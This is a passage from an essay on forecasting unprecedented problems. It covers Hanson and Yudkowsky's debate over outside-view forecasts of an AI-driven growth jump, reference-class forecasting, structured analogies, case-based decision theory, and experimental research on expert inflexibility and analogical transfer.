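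Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have foreseen the effects of human intelligence using only ideas tested before humans existed. Hanson admitted that some imaginary observers might not have had enough evidence to make a decent forecast. His rule of relying on tested ideas protects people from bad new ones, but it cannot guarantee that any tested idea will be good enough. Ideas that work in familiar cases also don't always work in unfamiliar ones. Newton's mechanics passed every test on ordinary moving objects for two centuries, but it gives the wrong answers for objects moving close to the speed of light.

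Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how people find the right abstraction. Hanson had said that how burdensome a hammer is to carry in a tool kit depends on its volume and mass. Yudkowsky pointed out that shape matters too, since a thin ten-foot pin takes up little space but would be very annoying to carry. People notice this by imagining themselves carrying the pin, which is reasoning about causes. So even someone who prefers tested categories may need an inside view to choose between them.

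Hanson offered a test of the idea that a small group with self-improving tools could race ahead of everyone else. In the 1960s Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, led a team that built computer tools to help it build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated video conferencing and linked documents to an astonished audience, but it lost most of its funding a few years later and never came close to dominating anything. Hanson thinks this happened because most tools need thousands of small improvements from a large community. Yudkowsky was flabbergasted by the comparison because he thought the feedback in Engelbart's project was far too weak. Testing an idea on near cases is good advice, but people can disagree about which cases are near.

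### A forecast from past growth

Hanson's boldest use of precedent is a forecast about the world economy. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), he divided the past into long eras of fairly steady growth, each ending in a sudden switch to much faster growth.

| Era | Time for the population or economy to double | Speed compared with the era before |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | About 250,000 years | Uncertain |
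| Farming | About 900 years | About 250 times as fast |
| Industry | About 15 years | About 60 times as fast |

More tentatively, Hanson proposed two earlier eras, one in which animal brains grew and one in which the universe did. If the next switch resembles the earlier ones, growth will become 60 to 250 times as fast. He wrote that the economy would then double in a week to a month. His own figures give slightly slower doubling, from about three weeks (15 years divided by 250) to about three months (15 years divided by 60).

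Hanson estimated the date of the next switch by counting doublings. The hunting era had nine, the farming era seven and the industrial era ten so far, so the switch already seemed overdue. When he used the 16 doublings of the brain-growth era instead, he expected the switch by around 2075.

Someone who trusts precedent can still expect life to change drastically. Hanson used past growth rates to predict an economy that doubles within weeks, and he used economic theory to identify a likely cause. He argued that no improvement to a single small industry could have such an effect, but that machines able to do most human mental work might, because wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries.

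Yudkowsky asked how surprised Hanson would be if the series did not continue. Hanson put the probability of that between a quarter and a half, which he called "one or two bits of surprise." An event with a probability of one half, like a coin landing heads, carries one bit of surprise, and an event with a probability of one quarter, like two heads in a row, carries two.

We can check whether this is a reasonable amount of doubt. Suppose that the next speed-up is exchangeable with the n earlier ones, so that it is equally likely to take any place when someone ranks them all by size. The probability that it falls between the smallest and the largest of the earlier ones is then

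P(within the past range) = (n − 1)/(n + 1)

The two best-documented switches, to farming and to industry, give a probability of 1/3. Adding the two speculative ones raises it to 3/5. Hanson gave a probability of one half to three quarters that the series would continue "roughly" as before. His range is a little higher, but "roughly" also allows for near misses. So he was not wildly overconfident, provided AI belongs in the series.

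Yudkowsky objected that using one word, "singularity," for brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI came very close to assuming the conclusion. Hanson answered that his list of events was not arbitrary, because economists had long studied how systems grow when their knowledge grows. That is a reason to group the cases, but a weaker reason to expect the same numbers again.

### A poor estimate may still be the best one

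Hanson responds to complaints about weak precedents by arguing that the alternatives are often weaker. In the 2005 exchange, he told Yudkowsky not to let "the best be the enemy of the good," because even a crude outside view is usually a big improvement on an inside view. He compared it to simple linear models, which add up a few facts about a case with fixed weights. These models often predict better than experts because the experts' errors are larger than the errors from wrongly treating the world as linear.

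Researchers have tested crude models on recurring questions, such as how well graduate students will do. The tests show that a crude model can beat a sophisticated one, but they cannot show that this still happens once the causes of the outcome have changed.

A better reason to trust some precedents is that planners carry their optimism into the next project, even if everything else about it is new. According to *The Outside View isn’t magic*, the outside view makes up for whatever planners don't understand about a project and corrects their steady bias toward optimism. People who regularly face the same situation tend to improve their understanding, but they remain too optimistic. A team building the first machine of its kind may therefore have good reason to distrust its own schedule, even if it has no useful records of similar machines.

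This argument works best for people's plans. Hanson extended it to technology in general with a question on the mailing list where he debated Yudkowsky. He asked whether we overestimate technical change because we imagine how an innovation will happen instead of checking how long similar ones took. But an outsider predicting someone else's invention may not be biased in the same direction as a team predicting when it will finish its own.

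A poor estimate can do harm if people forget that it is poor. If a town has no flood records for its own river, a neighboring river's record is better than nothing for deciding how many sandbags to buy, but it would be a bad reason to build houses by the water.

### The textbook that took eight years

The best-known story in favor of the outside view is Kahneman's own. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a course on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year he asked everyone to write down how long the rest of the work would take, and the estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman explains in *Beware the ‘inside view’* that one team member, Seymour Fox, was an expert in curriculum development and dean of a university's school of education. Kahneman asked him how similar teams had done.

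Fox said that about 40% of similar teams had given up. As far as he could recall, the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the result.

Fox had given his own estimate a few minutes earlier without using any of this knowledge. The precedents he then recalled were much closer to the truth, but this is one story, and they came from his memory alone. The project was also less new than it sounds. Although the subject was new to Israeli high schools and the problem was unfamiliar to most of the team, Fox had seen many teams try to write a curriculum where none existed.

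Kahneman and Lovallo wrote that it "should be obvious" that the outside view is more realistic than the inside view when people apply both with equal skill. That is probably true for a problem like Fox's.

### Reference-class forecasting

Flyvbjerg turned the outside view into a procedure for governments. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, describes three steps:

1. Find a group of similar past projects that is large enough for statistics but narrow enough for a fair comparison.
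2. Work out how often their costs exceeded the budget, and by how much.
3. Use these results to decide how much to add to the new project's budget.

Planners needed a better way to forecast costs. Average cost overruns were 44.7% for railways, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels and 20.4% for roads, and forecasts had not become more accurate in 70 years. If bad data or poor models had caused the overruns, forecasts should have improved as planners learned from their errors, and the errors should have averaged around zero. Flyvbjerg therefore attributes the overruns to optimism and to deliberate understatement of costs by people who want their projects approved.

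For Britain's Department for Transport, Bent Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi studied groups of completed projects, including 172 roads. A planner willing to accept an even chance of going over budget should add 15% to the estimated cost of a road, and one who will accept only a one-in-five chance should add 32%. For railways, the figures are 40% and 57%.

The first practical use came in October 2004, with a planned tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters had estimated a basic cost of £255 million and added £64 million for risks, making about £320 million. Engineers reviewing the plan for the Scottish Parliament multiplied the basic cost by 1.57 and got £400 million, which should have had an 80% chance of being enough.

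The Edinburgh example shows how to use the method but does not test its accuracy, because the city never built the line as planned. A single route made from parts of two proposed lines opened in 2014 and cost about £776 million. Even the higher forecast may therefore have been far too low, though it was for a different route. According to *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013), the most expensive project to use the method was London's £16 billion Crossrail. It opened in 2022, more than three years late, and cost nearly £19 billion. One overrun is weak evidence against the method, because a budget meant to be enough four times out of five should still be too small about one time in five.

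A fair test would count how many projects budgeted this way stayed within their limits. Even then, the result would be hard to interpret, because the forecast can change how people behave. Flyvbjerg acknowledges that contractors may spend a reserve simply because it is there, and recommends tight contracts to stop them. Promoters who know that officials will add 57% to their estimate also have a reason to make that estimate even lower.

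Flyvbjerg points out that most of these projects are new only to the people planning them. Other towns have had trams for over a century. He adds that comparable cases are harder to find when the technology is new, and concedes that the method may miss extreme outcomes that have no precedent.

### Structured analogies

Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, who study forecasting, tested the use of precedent on problems that lack good statistics. In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (2004), they gave experts short descriptions of eight real conflicts, most of them disguised, and asked them to choose the outcome of each from a list of three to six. The conflicts included a hostile takeover, a nurses' pay dispute and a quarrel between two countries over a dam.

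Some experts made unaided predictions. Others listed similar past conflicts, rated the similarity of each from 0 to 10, and marked which of the possible outcomes was closest to what had happened in each. The researchers then used the outcome of the most similar case as the forecast. Forecasts from these structured analogies were right 46% of the time, compared with 32% for the unaided experts and 28% for random guessing. The journal version, *Structured analogies for forecasting* (2007), has the same main results.

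The number of past cases an expert could think of made a large difference:

| Similar cases the expert thought of | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 34% |
| One | 53 | 38% |
| Two or more | 44 | 56% |

When experts had at least two cases and direct experience of the closest one, their forecasts were right 60% of the time, though there were only 23 such forecasts. Years of experience in managing conflicts did not help.

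Hanson could point out that whatever the experts thought was special about the new conflict usually misled them. In 22 instances, they listed similar cases and then predicted an outcome that did not match those cases. They were right only 25% of the time, while the researchers' rule would have been right 45% of the time.

This is better evidence than Kahneman's story, but it has weaknesses. There were only eight conflicts, and the experts were not randomly assigned to the two methods. Those willing to complete the longer questionnaire may have been more careful, and those who remembered several cases may already have known more about that kind of conflict. In the nurses' dispute, unaided judgment was more accurate, with 73% correct against 57%.

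The conflicts were new to the experts, but strikes and takeovers are familiar kinds of event. Even so, the experts asked to use analogies could not think of one in nearly a third of attempts (44 of 141). Green and Armstrong counted these as unaided forecasts. This was reasonable for comparing the methods, but it means the 46% applies only where someone had a precedent to use.

Lovallo, Carmina Clarke and Colin Camerer (2012), in *Robust Analogizing and the Outside View*, examined how people choose their cases. They studied private equity investors, who buy companies to sell them at a profit, and forecasts of film revenues. Because people risk settling on one or two memorable cases, Lovallo and colleagues recommend collecting many and weighting each by its similarity to the new one. This could help film executives, who overestimate potential box-office revenue most of the time, according to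 *McKinsey Quarterly*. But a new film or company purchase is only mildly new, because there are thousands of earlier ones to compare it with.

Green and Armstrong also tried adding up similarity ratings and choosing the outcome with the highest total. This was right only 39% of the time, worse than relying on the closest case. People can sensibly average film revenues, but not a yes-or-no outcome such as whether a strike happens. And with only two or three analogies per expert, an extra case may more often be a bad match than a useful one.

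### Case-based decision theory

The economic theorists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler made a formal theory out of this kind of reasoning in *Case-Based Decision Theory* (1995). Standard decision theory asks people to list everything that might happen and give each possibility a probability, which is hard to do for a very new problem. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory, people need only remember what they did before and how it turned out. The value of taking action a in a new problem p is

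U(a) = Σ s(p, q) · u(r)

The sum covers every remembered case in which someone took action a in an old problem q and got result r. The similarity between the new problem p and the old one is s(p, q), and u(r) is the payoff. A payoff of zero means the result was just good enough, so disappointing results have negative payoffs. An action that nobody remembers trying has a value of zero.

Suppose a farmer has moved to a new valley and must choose between wheat and barley. She remembers four fields:

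| Crop | Similarity to the new field | Payoff | Similarity × payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 0.8 | +5 | +4.0 |
| Wheat | 0.4 | −5 | −2.0 |
| Barley | 0.6 | +2 | +1.2 |
| Barley | 0.5 | +2 | +1.0 |

Wheat gets a total of 2.0 and barley 2.2, so she plants barley. If both totals had been negative, a crop she had never grown would have been a better choice, because its total would be zero. Under the theory, it is therefore best to try something new only when every familiar option has been disappointing.

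If she moves to another continent, where the soil and weather are so different that every similarity is a hundredth of what it was, the totals fall to 0.020 and 0.022. Barley is still ahead, but if the similarity of the first wheat field is really 0.010 and not 0.008, wheat rises to 0.030 and wins. An error of 0.002 would have made no difference in the valley, and no farmer could judge similarity that precisely. As the similarities approach zero, so do both totals. At zero, the theory gives her no reason to choose between wheat, barley and a crop she has never seen.

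Gilboa and Schmeidler also considered using an average, which divides each total by the sum of its similarities. In the valley, wheat then scores 1.67 and barley 2.0. The scores are the same on the other continent, because dividing cancels the hundredfold drop in similarity. The calculation breaks down only when the similarities are all zero, since it would mean dividing zero by zero. Anyone who uses an average of past cases to make a forecast should therefore say separately how much the new case resembles them. Hanson did this when he put the chance of his growth forecast failing at between a quarter and a half.

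To apply the theory, the farmer has to supply her own judgments of how similar two fields are. Two people who disagree about what AI resembles can therefore both apply it correctly and reach opposite conclusions.

### What counts as an outside view?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, objected in 2021 that people were applying the term "outside view" to much more than the methods researchers had tested. He had heard people use it for extending a trend, averaging several models, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias and dismissing an idea because it sounded like science fiction. He thought only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class.

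Kokotajlo had nothing against most of these methods, and thought that even a suspicion of weird ideas had its place. He objected to calling them "the outside view" because the name gave them a good reputation they had not earned. For example, someone who thinks that AI researchers are too excited might push a forecast back by ten years and call this the outside view. But that person hasn't counted any cases, and the ten years came from intuition, which the outside view was supposed to replace. Kokotajlo advised people to drop the term and name the method they are using.

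The objection limits what the evidence from Flyvbjerg's work on roads and Green and Armstrong's work on conflicts can support, without undermining the evidence itself. That evidence does not show that experts deserve more trust than a detailed argument, or that strange predictions are usually false. We may not need to drop the term, since asking which cases someone has in mind takes only a few seconds.

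In reply to Kokotajlo, Yudkowsky proposed that a forecaster is using an analogy rather than a reference class if the new case differs from the old ones more than they differ from one another. A new road easily counts as part of a reference class, because it is much like earlier roads. Hanson's growth forecast is harder to place, because hunting, farming and factory work already have very little in common. Hanson could argue that an economy of thinking machines is no stranger than a factory would have seemed to a hunter.

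## Does expertise help or hinder when the problem changes?

Experts have usually seen more cases than anyone else in their field, so they have the most precedents to draw on and perhaps the most habits to unlearn. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied this by giving people problems where a familiar method is no longer the best or no longer works. The best-known of these experiments tested people who had practiced a method for only a few minutes, not experts.

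### Luchins's water jars

In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins described experiments in which people had to measure out water using three unmarked jars. Suppose the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the goal is 100. One can fill the 127-unit jar, then pour from it to fill the 21-unit jar once and the 3-unit jar twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100 units.

After five problems that all worked this way, Luchins set two that also had a shortcut. With jars of 23, 49 and 3, for example, the usual method gives 20, but so does filling the first jar and pouring off 3. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet report in *Inflexibility of experts—Reality or myth?* (2008) that more than 80% of people missed the shortcut. Luchins then set a problem that only the shortcut could solve, and 64% failed, compared with 5% of people who had not done the practice problems.

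Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, and it is fairly easy to weaken. When Luchins told people "Don't be blind," more than half found a shortcut, according to Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022). Vallée-Tourangeau, Euden and Hearn found in *Einstellung defused* that letting people pour water between real jars also helped.

Luchins believed that one practice problem had as much effect as many, but he never tested this properly. In *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, Crooks and McNeil (2009) gave 81 students between 0 and 40 practice problems.

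| Practice problems | Used the shortcut on both of the first two problems that allowed it | Solved the problem that required it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 95% |
| 1 | 22% | 89% |
| 5 | 27% | 100% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 12% | 75% |
| 40 | 7% | 43% |

After a single practice problem, most students missed the shortcut on problems where the long method still worked. It took far more practice to make them miss it on problems where the long method failed. The groups were small, so the individual percentages are rough. Tiredness might explain some of the decline, but the students who did 40 practice problems got 98% of them right and were the fastest by the end.

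Missing a shortcut is not always foolish. Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Reconstructing the Einstellung Effect*, explain Luchins's results as a sensible use of limited time. A simplified version of the idea is that looking for a shortcut pays only if

p × g > c

where p is the share of problems that have a shortcut, g is the time a shortcut saves and c is the time it takes to look. If looking takes 10 seconds and a shortcut saves 20, more than half of the problems must have one. None of Luchins's practice problems did. This excuses the people who missed the first shortcuts, but not those who were stuck on the last problem, where the old method had plainly stopped working. And a scientist who might save years of work should look for a better method even if the chance of finding one is small.

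### Chess players and the smothered mate

Bilalić and colleagues wanted to know whether years of expertise have the same effect. They showed strong chess players a position with two ways to force checkmate and asked for the shortest win, with no time limit. The "smothered mate," a trick young players learn, took five moves. A less familiar mate took three.

Every player saw the smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter win, typically for less than ten seconds. Those who missed it were then shown the same position with one bishop on a different square, so that the smothered mate no longer worked.

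| Level | Found the short win when the smothered mate was possible | Found it when the smothered mate was impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster | 100% | Not tested |
| International Master | 50% | 100% |
| Master | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Master | 0% | 100% |

The players who missed the short win were therefore able to find it, but the familiar solution kept them from seeing it. A second experiment used five positions of a more ordinary kind, one of which every expert solved. On the other four, Masters found the best move 69% of the time when a familiar alternative was present, about as often as players rated 600 points lower did without one (66%). This is a large loss of skill, since the rating formula predicts that a player rated 600 points below an opponent will score only about 3 points in 100 games.

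Twelve other strong players who looked at both solutions to the first problem overestimated how many players would find the shorter one. They guessed 74% of Masters and 59% of Candidate Masters, but the actual figures were 18% and 0%.

In *Why good thoughts block better ones* (2008), the same researchers recorded where players looked. Players who said they were searching for alternatives kept looking at the squares that mattered for the familiar solution. In a later summary, *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet suggest that this unconscious narrowing of attention causes many other errors in reasoning. That is a broad conclusion to draw from chess, but it would explain why sincerely trying to keep an open mind may not be enough.

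Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, found a limit to the effect. When the familiar move was good but not the best, 8 of 17 experts and 8 of 17 novices chose it. When the familiar move was a blunder, no expert chose it. The experts knew enough to reject a bad move, but many didn't notice when a fairly good one could be improved on. Experts are therefore most likely to miss a better option when a familiar method still works well enough.

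### Were the strongest players less affected?

All six grandmasters found the three-move win. On the four harder positions in the second experiment, grandmasters and International Masters together found the best move 92% of the time, compared with 35% for Candidate Masters.

The third experiment is the most interesting because the players had to abandon an exception to a rule. Bilalić and colleagues recruited twelve specialists in one line of play. In the first position, a well-known plan worked. In the second, a bishop stood on a different square and the plan failed, as the specialists knew. In the third, the bishop was still on that square, but a knight had moved too and the plan worked again. Everyone solved the first two positions. Four of the five grandmasters solved the third, and none of the other seven players did.

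Most of the players who failed had thought of the right plan and rejected it. The grandmasters also rejected it at first, but they didn't like the other plans either, so they re-examined it in more detail. Bilalić and colleagues conclude that "the way to avoid inflexibility is not less expertise but more."

This seems right for chess, although the study included only eleven confirmed grandmasters. But the three-move win was unusual rather than new. The researchers' explanation is that the best players remember rare patterns better, so they had more precedents to draw on. That is a good reason to ask a grandmaster about an odd chess position, but it is weak evidence about problems that no experience has covered.

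### When the rules change

Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg came closer to testing such a problem in 1989, when they had bridge players compete against a computer under altered rules. Some changes affected only how the game looked, while others, such as a new bidding procedure, affected its structure. Changes in appearance caused more trouble for novices, and structural changes caused more trouble for experts.

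The experts' advantage shrank, but they still played the altered game better than the novices, even though people often cite this result as evidence that expertise makes people rigid. Experts also had more skill to lose, which may account for some of their larger drop, though it doesn't explain why the changes in appearance hurt novices more.

Wiley (1998), in *Expertise as mental set*, describes a 1991 study in which accountants and novices read about a tax law that ruled out certain standard deductions. The experienced accountants were less likely than the novices to apply it correctly. *Overcoming the Shadow of Expertise* adds that new rules lowered the performance of experienced practitioners, while students learned quickly and improved. Presumably, the accountants had claimed those deductions many times, and the new law looked like a small amendment to what they already knew.

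Bilalić and colleagues object that changing the rules of bridge creates a new game, at which nobody is an expert. They are right that such a study can't show that bridge experts are inflexible at bridge. But a problem is unprecedented because something has changed that nobody has experience with, and the altered bridge game models this better than the chess positions do. In those positions, the rules stayed the same and strong players could recognize the best move.

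### Baseball fans and beer servers

Jennifer Wiley tested whether knowledge can mislead people even when they are trying to be creative. In *Negative Effects of Domain Knowledge on Creative Problem Solving* (1997), an early version of the work, Wiley gave 24 students sets of three words and asked for a fourth word that makes a phrase with each. For "plate," "broken" and "shot," the answer is "glass." A baseball fan is likely to think of "home," which goes with "plate" and "broken" but not with "shot."

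The students who knew more about baseball solved 15% of these misleading puzzles, compared with 40% for the others. On puzzles unrelated to baseball, both groups solved 50%. Each group had only 12 people with five misleading puzzles each, so the difference is between about 9 correct answers and 24. If baseball words came to mind more easily for the "high-knowledge" students, one would expect them to do better when the baseball answer was right, but they did not (38% against 40%). These students were not experts in any strict sense, since they needed to answer only 15 of 45 baseball questions correctly to qualify.

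*Semantic Accessibility Is Associated with Reduced Experience-Induced Heuristic Fixation* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found that a few minutes of practice did similar harm. Thirty people attempted a Chinese version of the word puzzles. They solved 40.9% of the puzzles when they came to them fresh, but only 25.2% after practice puzzles whose shared answer was now wrong. Extra practice seemed to do more harm when the right answer was a character with few common associations, but those puzzles were harder anyway, and a smaller comparison with matched puzzles did not show that extra practice made performance worse. The study provides better evidence that practice can mislead people than it does about what protects them.

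One surprising finding, that experience with handling drinks makes people worse at judging how liquid behaves, has not held up. In *The Price of Expertise*, Hecht and Proffitt (1995) asked people in Munich to draw the surface of the water in a tilted glass. The surface stays level however far the glass tilts, but servers and bartenders got this wrong more often than other groups. Hecht and Proffitt suggested that people who carry drinks for a living learn to watch the liquid relative to the glass rather than the ground. Two years later, in *Experience and the Water-Level Task Revisited*, Vasta and colleagues found the opposite in North America, but many writers went on citing only the original result.

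Tenney, Rochford and colleagues (2026), in *A Replication Examining Occupational Experience and Performance on the Water-Level Task*, returned to Munich's Oktoberfest with a much larger sample and a plan published in advance. Of the 370 people left after exclusions, 59% of servers and bartenders drew the water line within five degrees of level, compared with 51% of students and bus drivers. That difference could easily be chance, and it is in the opposite direction from the original claim. The researchers also noticed that servers seemed less worried about spilling the beer than about putting the heavy mugs down quickly.

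This failure is a reason to be cautious about the bridge and baseball studies, which are also old and often cited as examples of the same effect. It does not undermine the water jar or chess results, which rest on different experiments.

### What physicists see in a problem

Experts also notice things that novices miss. In 1981 Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser asked eight doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates who had just taken a mechanics course to sort 24 mechanics problems from a textbook by how they would solve them.

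The undergraduates sorted the problems mainly by surface similarity, putting those about springs in one pile and those about slopes in another. The doctoral students sorted them by the physical principle needed to solve them, so a block sliding down a slope could go with a weight on a spring because conservation of energy solves both. The same difference appeared when the researchers wrote new problems in which similar objects required different principles, though only a few people took that test.

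This may explain the pattern in the bridge study. Experts who recognize the structure of a game are not confused by new names or pictures, but they rely on that structure, so they play worse when it changes. Novices rely more on what they can see.

The physicists' skill therefore helps most with a problem that looks new but works in a familiar way. It is less useful when no known principle is the right one, because every pile stands for a principle that physicists already have. In the late nineteenth century, the light given off by hot objects looked like a problem for existing physics, but Max Planck could derive the right formula in 1900 only by assuming that energy comes in discrete amounts. By then he had worked on heat for two decades and knew which of the usual methods had failed.

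### Routine and adaptive experts

In 1986, the psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki proposed two kinds of expert. Routine experts carry out familiar procedures quickly and accurately. Adaptive experts also understand why the procedures work, so they can change them or invent new ones. For example, a routine baker can make the same excellent cake every day, while an adaptive baker who runs out of eggs knows what eggs do in the cake and can look for a substitute.

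Hatano and Inagaki thought people become adaptive when their conditions vary, when they can experiment without serious consequences for mistakes, and when those around them value understanding as well as quick results. Practice on the water jars lacks these conditions, because the same method works every time and people have no reason to ask why. Chess players constantly meet slightly different positions, and they lose games when they overlook the differences. This might be why more practice made people worse with water jars, while the most experienced chess players did best.

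Inagaki later found a similar effect in young children who had raised goldfish at home. They predicted a frog's behavior better than other children did, although they had never kept a frog. One child reasoned that a baby frog could not stay small, because the goldfish had grown. The children had learned something about living things from feeding their fish and could apply it to another animal. But most of the same causes affect frogs and goldfish, so the frog was not an entirely new problem, and families who keep pets may differ from other families in other ways.

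The distinction is useful but hard to apply in advance. If we call people adaptive only after they have coped with a change, we haven't explained why they coped. A better test is to ask experts what each step of their method is for and what they would do without it. An accountant who can explain why the law allows a deduction should find it easier to notice when that reason no longer applies, though the tax studies did not test this.

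### When to trust an expert's intuition

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors in expert judgment, while the psychologist Gary Klein admired the intuition of people such as firefighters, who often make good decisions without consciously comparing their options. In 2009 they published a joint paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, expecting to disagree more than they did. They concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust only under two conditions:

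1. The environment is regular enough for the signs an expert can notice to predict what will happen.
2. The expert has had a chance to learn those regularities through long practice and good feedback.

Burning buildings obey physical laws, and a fire commander soon finds out whether a judgment was right. People who pick stocks also get plenty of feedback, but little public information reliably predicts which shares will do well. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who was good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He examined their tongues with his fingers without washing his hands between patients, so he was giving them the disease.

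An unprecedented problem always fails the second condition, at least for the part that is new, because nobody has had feedback on how the new cause behaves. It may still meet the first. Bridge with a new bidding procedure, for example, is as regular as ordinary bridge, and players could become good at it after enough games. Lenat's assumption that what works changes only slowly from one situation to the next might hold within the new game but fail between the old game and the new one. But more practice will not help if the new cause is erratic, and practice is impossible if the problem arises only once.

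Experts may not notice that a condition has failed. Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, since an intuition feels much the same whether or not good experience supports it. They add that professionals can have skill in some parts of their work and none in others. A surgeon trying a new kind of implant can probably trust an intuition about bleeding, but not one about how the implant will hold up in twenty years.

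Both conditions concern intuition, but experts can also reason deliberately. The grandmasters who went back to a plan they had rejected solved the position by reconsidering their first impression. When a problem changes, experts may therefore be most valuable for what they can work out and check.

### From puzzles to research

Experimenters choose their puzzles to mislead people. Wiley wrote "plate, broken, shot" so that a baseball fan would go wrong, and Luchins picked numbers for which the long method worked five times in a row. Such experiments show that familiar methods can keep people from seeing better ones, but we can't use them to estimate how often this happens to working scientists, whose familiar methods may be right nearly every time.

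Scientists also have much longer to recover. The chess players gave up on a shorter win after several seconds, and Wiley's students had 30 seconds after seeing the third word. A researcher can return to a problem for years and hear from colleagues who approach it differently. But a researcher has also had years to get used to a method, though nobody has shown that the effect of 40 water jar problems can be extrapolated to a career. The chess results suggest that it can't, at least where the work is varied.

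In other ways the puzzles are easier than research. The chess players knew they were looking for the shortest win, and the accountants had just read the new law. Nobody tells researchers that the rules have changed or that a better solution exists. If their usual method keeps producing acceptable results, they are in the same position as Sheridan and Reingold's chess experts, about half of whom settled for a good move when a better one was available.

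Some evidence comes from outside puzzle experiments. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* describes people who had to work out a probability from simple counts, such as how many people out of a thousand have a disease. Many made the problem harder by converting the counts into percentages, as they had learned to do at school.

In 2000, Stephan Lewandowsky and Kim Kirsner asked experienced Australian firefighters to predict how bushfires would spread. According to Bilalić and colleagues, the firefighters made opposite predictions about the same kind of fire depending on the problem's context. One senior expert resolved a contradictory case that had confused all the others. This fits the chess results, but it is evidence from only one person, and the fire still followed laws that all the firefighters had spent years learning.

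## Do outsiders see real similarities that insiders discount?

If a familiar method can keep experts from noticing a better one, people who never learned the method may have an advantage. Outsiders, who trained in another field, sometimes say that a problem looks just like one they already know how to solve. Insiders, who trained in the problem's own field, often answer that the two are nothing alike.

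An outsider may see a similarity only because they don't know about the differences that outweigh it. For example, a plumber might think of an artery as a pipe without knowing that arteries widen when more blood flows through them. But insiders can also be wrong to discount a similarity. They may give too much weight to differences that don't affect the outcome, or they may not know the abstraction that would show that the two cases share a structure.

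Hanson made this last point in 2008, replying to Yudkowsky's criticism of people who expected a computer network to think because it resembled a brain. He argued that what one person takes for a surface similarity may be a structural one to someone who understands abstractions the first person does not.

Outsiders do sometimes see real similarities that insiders discount. In 1842 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, showed at 17 that the equations for heat flowing steadily through a solid have the same form as those for electric attraction. Anyone who had solved a problem about one could then reuse the answer for the other, even though heat and electricity do not look alike.

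We can't tell from Hanson's reply who is right in a particular case, because anyone with a bad analogy can also say that the critics lack the right abstraction. Thomson could settle the matter by writing down both sets of equations and comparing them, but most people with an analogy have no equations to compare.

### Matching relations

In 1983 the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed structure mapping, a more general account of how people compare two cases. It distinguishes attributes, which describe one thing (the Sun is yellow), from relations, which connect two or more things (the Sun attracts a planet). Higher-order relations connect other relations, as when the Sun's attraction causes the planet to revolve around it.

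Gentner used the old comparison between the solar system and an atom. Someone who makes this comparison does roughly the following:

1. Pair the Sun with the nucleus and a planet with an electron.
2. Drop the attributes, since nobody expects a nucleus to be yellow.
3. Keep the relations that form a connected system. The Sun is much heavier than the planet and attracts it, and together these facts explain the orbit. The Sun is also hotter than the planet, but this has nothing to do with the orbit, so people leave it out.
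4. Fill in what is missing. If the nucleus is heavier than the electron and attracts it, then the electron should revolve around the nucleus.

In these terms, surface similarity is mostly a match between attributes, and structural similarity is a match between relations. People get better at noticing relations as they grow up. When Gentner asked how a cloud is like a sponge, young children tended to say that both are round and fluffy, while adults said that both can hold water and give it back.

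A match between relations can still mislead outsiders, because they may not know about the relation that matters. According to the physics of 1911, an electron circling a nucleus should give off energy and spiral inward almost at once, while planets stay in orbit. Physicists who knew this were right to worry about the comparison, because electrons turned out not to travel in planet-like orbits.

### The tumor and the fortress

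In experiments from 1980 and 1983, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak studied how people use an analogy from a distant subject. Their puzzle, by the psychologist Karl Duncker, was about a patient with a stomach tumor. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumor would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumor.

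Some people first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. The roads are mined and a large force would set off the mines, so the general sends small groups along different roads to arrive at the same time. The approximate results were:

| What people had to go on | Found the converging rays |
|---|---|
| The puzzle alone | 10% |
| The puzzle and the fortress story | 30% |
| The puzzle, the story and a hint that the story might help | 75% |

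Psychologists call it transfer when someone successfully uses what they learned from one problem on another. About 45 out of every 100 people managed this only after someone told them to think of the fortress story. Holyoak and Kyunghee Koh later replaced the fortress with a light bulb that someone repairs with converging lasers, which have more in common with X-rays than an army does. More people then saw the connection unaided.

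This suggests that insiders may also miss a similarity without ever discounting it, because the analogy never comes to mind. A retired general, who knows military strategy well, would probably think of it without the hint.

Gick and Holyoak also tried to help people find the general principle. Stating it alongside a single story helped little. But when people compared two stories, such as the fortress and an oil-well fire put out with many small hoses, they were more likely to solve the tumor problem without a hint. They did best if they had described the similarity in general terms. This gives Hanson some support, since someone who knows two fields well may have found an abstraction that a specialist in only one had no reason to look for.

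The experiments provide much less evidence about bad analogies. Gick and Holyoak chose a story that fitted the problem, so everyone who used it was right to do so. In a real hospital, an outsider might apply the fortress story to every problem, including those it doesn't fit.

### Problems that insiders could not solve

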